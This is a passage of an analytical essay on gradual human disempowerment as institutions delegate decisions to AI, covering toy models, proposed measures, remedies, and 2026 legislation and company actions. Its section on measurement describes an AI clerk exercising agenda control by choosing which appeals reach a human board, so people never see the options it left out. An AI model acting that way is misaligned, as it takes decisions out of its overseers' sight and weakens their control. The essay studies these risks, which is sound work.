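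He counts it in the model's favour that capacity collapses whatever rates he tries. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and any lasting delegation will eventually exhaust it. If the institution trained enough people each year to restore 5% of its original capacity, its capacity would settle at about 29% of the original level (0.05 ÷ 0.17) instead of falling towards zero.

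Sahoo's check against American budget data doesn't help much either. He reports that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%. But the federal government spent well over $2.5 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion can't have been 86% of it. Both percentages would fit a total of about $175 billion, so perhaps they compare prevention only with emergency spending. Even then, the result would depend heavily on which programmes he counted as prevention.

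The idea is more plausible than this evidence makes it seem. Regulators acted within weeks of the flash crash, while Robodebt, whose victims were scattered, ran for more than four years. But officials can sometimes act on a danger they have only read about. The United States banned most CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

### How much warning is enough

Whether a warning comes in time depends on how fast delegation spreads and how long people take to agree on a response. Suppose the share of some kind of decision that institutions delegate to AI goes from 10% to 90% in four years, following an S-curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few decisions are left to delegate. On the simplest curve of this shape, the ratio of delegated to undelegated decisions grows by the same factor every year. Going from 1:9 to 9:1 is an 81-fold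 increase, so the ratio triples each year.

In this example, in which all the numbers are invented, the public becomes alarmed when the share reaches 20%, a ratio of 1:4, and a law takes effect three years later. By then the ratio has tripled three times, to 27:4, and the share is 87%. If delegation spreads at half the speed, the ratio grows about 5.2-fold in those three years and the share reaches 57%. The table shows what happens if the alarm comes sooner or the law takes effect faster.

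| | 10% to 90% in four years | 10% to 90% in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm at 20%, law three years later** | 87% | 57% |
| **Alarm at 10%, law three years later** | 75% | 37% |
| **Alarm at 20%, law one year later** | 43% | 30% |

Cutting two years from the time it takes to pass a law helps much more than noticing earlier, because in the faster case the share goes from 10% to 20% in only about nine months. A country that kept a law ready, or gave a regulator power to act without a new law, could do better than a country with excellent forecasters and a slow parliament.

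The model leaves out a great deal, above all that a law can reverse delegation as well as stop it. Dutch councils took streets back from cars long after most families had bought one. A law passed when delegation had reached 87% could still require caseworkers to decide appeals, provided there were caseworkers to hire. In the faster case there probably would be, because institutions delegated 67 of those 87 percentage points after the alarm. People were still making most of the decisions three years earlier, and many would remember how. Fast adoption leaves less time to act, but also less time for people to forget how to do their jobs. The danger that they forget grows if the law is still being discussed for another 15 years.

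A high share does not mean that people have lost control either, as hurricane forecasting shows. The model also assumes that delegation continues as before while legislators argue. Companies that expect a strict law might automate less, or they might automate quickly in the hope that the law will exempt existing systems. Finally, the model assumes that somebody is measuring the share, because otherwise the alarm would not go off.

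### What anyone could measure

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) states that no widely accepted measure of human influence exists. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with AI's share of economic output, measured separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category because they credit a machine's earnings to its owner. Statisticians would also have to decide, for example, how much of a lawyer's fee to attribute to the AI that drafted the contract. However, they have published labour's share of income for decades, and watching it for a steep fall would be a reasonable substitute.

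Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Some companies have partial figures for their own operations. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many research tasks its agents finish without help. But nobody collects such figures across an economy.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a similar index for culture. One part measures the share of people's attention that goes to work AI didn't make. If AI produces 20% of the music people listen to and 40% of the news they read, and the two count equally, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.7. Another part measures the share of decisions about what to show people that had meaningful human oversight, giving more weight to channels with larger audiences. The index is still a proposal, and "meaningful" would be hard to define.

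All these measures count useful and harmful delegation alike, a weakness that *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* identifies. RAND suggests watching how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide, but overrides could become rarer because the AI improved or because reviewers stopped reading. *A few quick thoughts* proposes telling the two apart by slipping in cases that a reviewer ought to reject. A reviewer who catches only five of 50 planted errors isn't doing her job, but one who catches 45 is, even if she rarely overrides the system.

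Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The same method should work for benefit claims. A commenter on the post warned that it would mostly catch errors somebody had thought to plant, and would miss officials who see a fault but keep quiet because admitting it would create a legal liability. Several officials involved in Robodebt kept quiet for that reason.

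Moon and Boudreaux take a more mathematical approach, identifying which groups can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. On a five-member appeals board that decides by majority, any three members can settle it. If AI systems hold two seats, the three people can still outvote them, but with a third seat the AI systems can outvote the two remaining people every time. AI's share of the seats rises only from 40% to 60%, but the power to decide passes entirely from the people to the AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want to track who belongs to the smallest groups that can decide.

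That method could miss a case in which an AI clerk chooses which appeals reach a five-person board. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux considers it the subtlest way to lose influence, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. In June 2026 RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decisions.

The most ambitious proposal is a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was trying to build it with others. Duvenaud thinks the task is very hard because someone has to define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened otherwise. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, including one on how quickly society is adopting AI, but none on disempowerment.

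The closest thing so far to a working measure covers individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, claims to be the first systematic large-scale analysis of its kind, but it could not explain why the share of risky conversations seemed to be rising. An index for whole institutions would probably have the same problem, and lawmakers would want to know the cause before they acted.

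### Remedies, tried and untried

People have tried human veto points more than any other remedy. Kulveit and colleagues want laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. But having seven people sign off on its campaign did Starbucks Korea no good. Duvenaud predicted in his interview that politicians would continue promising to keep humans in the loop and that competition would make those promises ineffective.

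Sahoo adds that a right to challenge AI decisions can make matters worse, because people who see a formal appeals process may accept more delegation without noticing that appeals almost never succeed. A government could guard against this by publishing the success rate. A rate near zero might still mean that the original decisions were good, so someone would have to recheck a sample of them.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could go back to human decisions. Some institutions already do this with other technologies. The US Navy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but resumed in the 2010s because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Since January 2025, banks in the European Union have had to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier and test that plan. But a bank can usually pass by moving to another supplier,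 so the rule doesn't ensure that anyone could do the work by hand.

The benefits office could switch its system off for one day a year. On the first such day, its four caseworkers would get through 100 of the 1,000 files. The exercise wouldn't give the minister any more caseworkers, but it would measure a loss that nobody had noticed, and newspapers could report the figure. This partly answers Sahoo, whose argument depends on the loss going unnoticed.

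Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems may own. Existing law largely does this by default, because an AI is not a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws to keep it that way. These limits would matter a great deal if AI systems began to accumulate property, but they don't cover a company that people own and AI runs.

Kulveit and colleagues regard most of their proposals as stopgaps. Sahoo would go further and give agencies that work on slow dangers constitutionally protected budgets, so that emergencies couldn't use up the money. He has tested this only in his model, where it delays the point of no return from about 18 years to 38.

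### What governments and companies did in 2026

Politicians noticed AI in 2026. In July, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, each of which would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. The AI policy publication Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

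AI was also a newly prominent issue in November's midterm elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Strong legislation still became much more likely, although it would need President Trump's signature.

Most of this activity concerns dangers other than dependence. Auditors in Illinois will examine the companies that build AI, but those audits won't show whether a welfare agency could still work without AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see all of these, as Sahoo would expect. But a law that saved caseworkers' jobs would also preserve the minister's ability to switch the system off, even if voters supported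 it only for the jobs.

The European Union already had a law aimed at delegation, the AI Act. It places duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, and requires that people be able to oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main delay is 16 months, long enough for delegation to rise from 50% to 81% in the faster version of the model. The European Commission first proposed the act in April 2021, so the main high-risk rules will have taken more than six and a half years to come into effect, over twice the three years in the model.

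The same amendment banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, a ban that took effect in December 2026. Europe acted quickly on a harm with identifiable victims and put off rules against a less visible one. This fits the pattern Sahoo describes but doesn't prove he is right about the cause. The Commission said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies needed to comply with them weren't ready.

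AI companies can act faster than legislators. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic was acting before it knew of any specific harm, which Collingridge's dilemma makes hard. The effect may be tiny, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which doesn't bind its rivals.

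An agreement among companies would bind them and change the payoffs in the two-firm game. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The companies therefore face the same measurement problem as the designers of a disempowerment index, though they have better data and more incentive to cheat.

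### Two rules for scientists

Scientists changed some of their own rules within months. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, was receiving about twice as many papers a month as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more papers with little substance, so from October 2026 it limited each submitter to two a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October. They might have risen further without the cap. But a limit on each person can't hold down the total if more people submit papers, which AI makes easier.

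STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried a rule closer to the problem of lost control. Authors may still use AI, but each paper for the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee also limited each author to five papers and made all submissions public with their authors' names.

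These rules didn't keep the number of submissions down either. The public list had 1,665 in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. But the video requirement is meant to check whether authors still understand what AI helped them produce. It is one of the few 2026 rules that test this directly, and it takes very little effort for an author who understands her paper. An author who doesn't could have AI write a script and rehearse it, so reviewers may need to ask questions as well.
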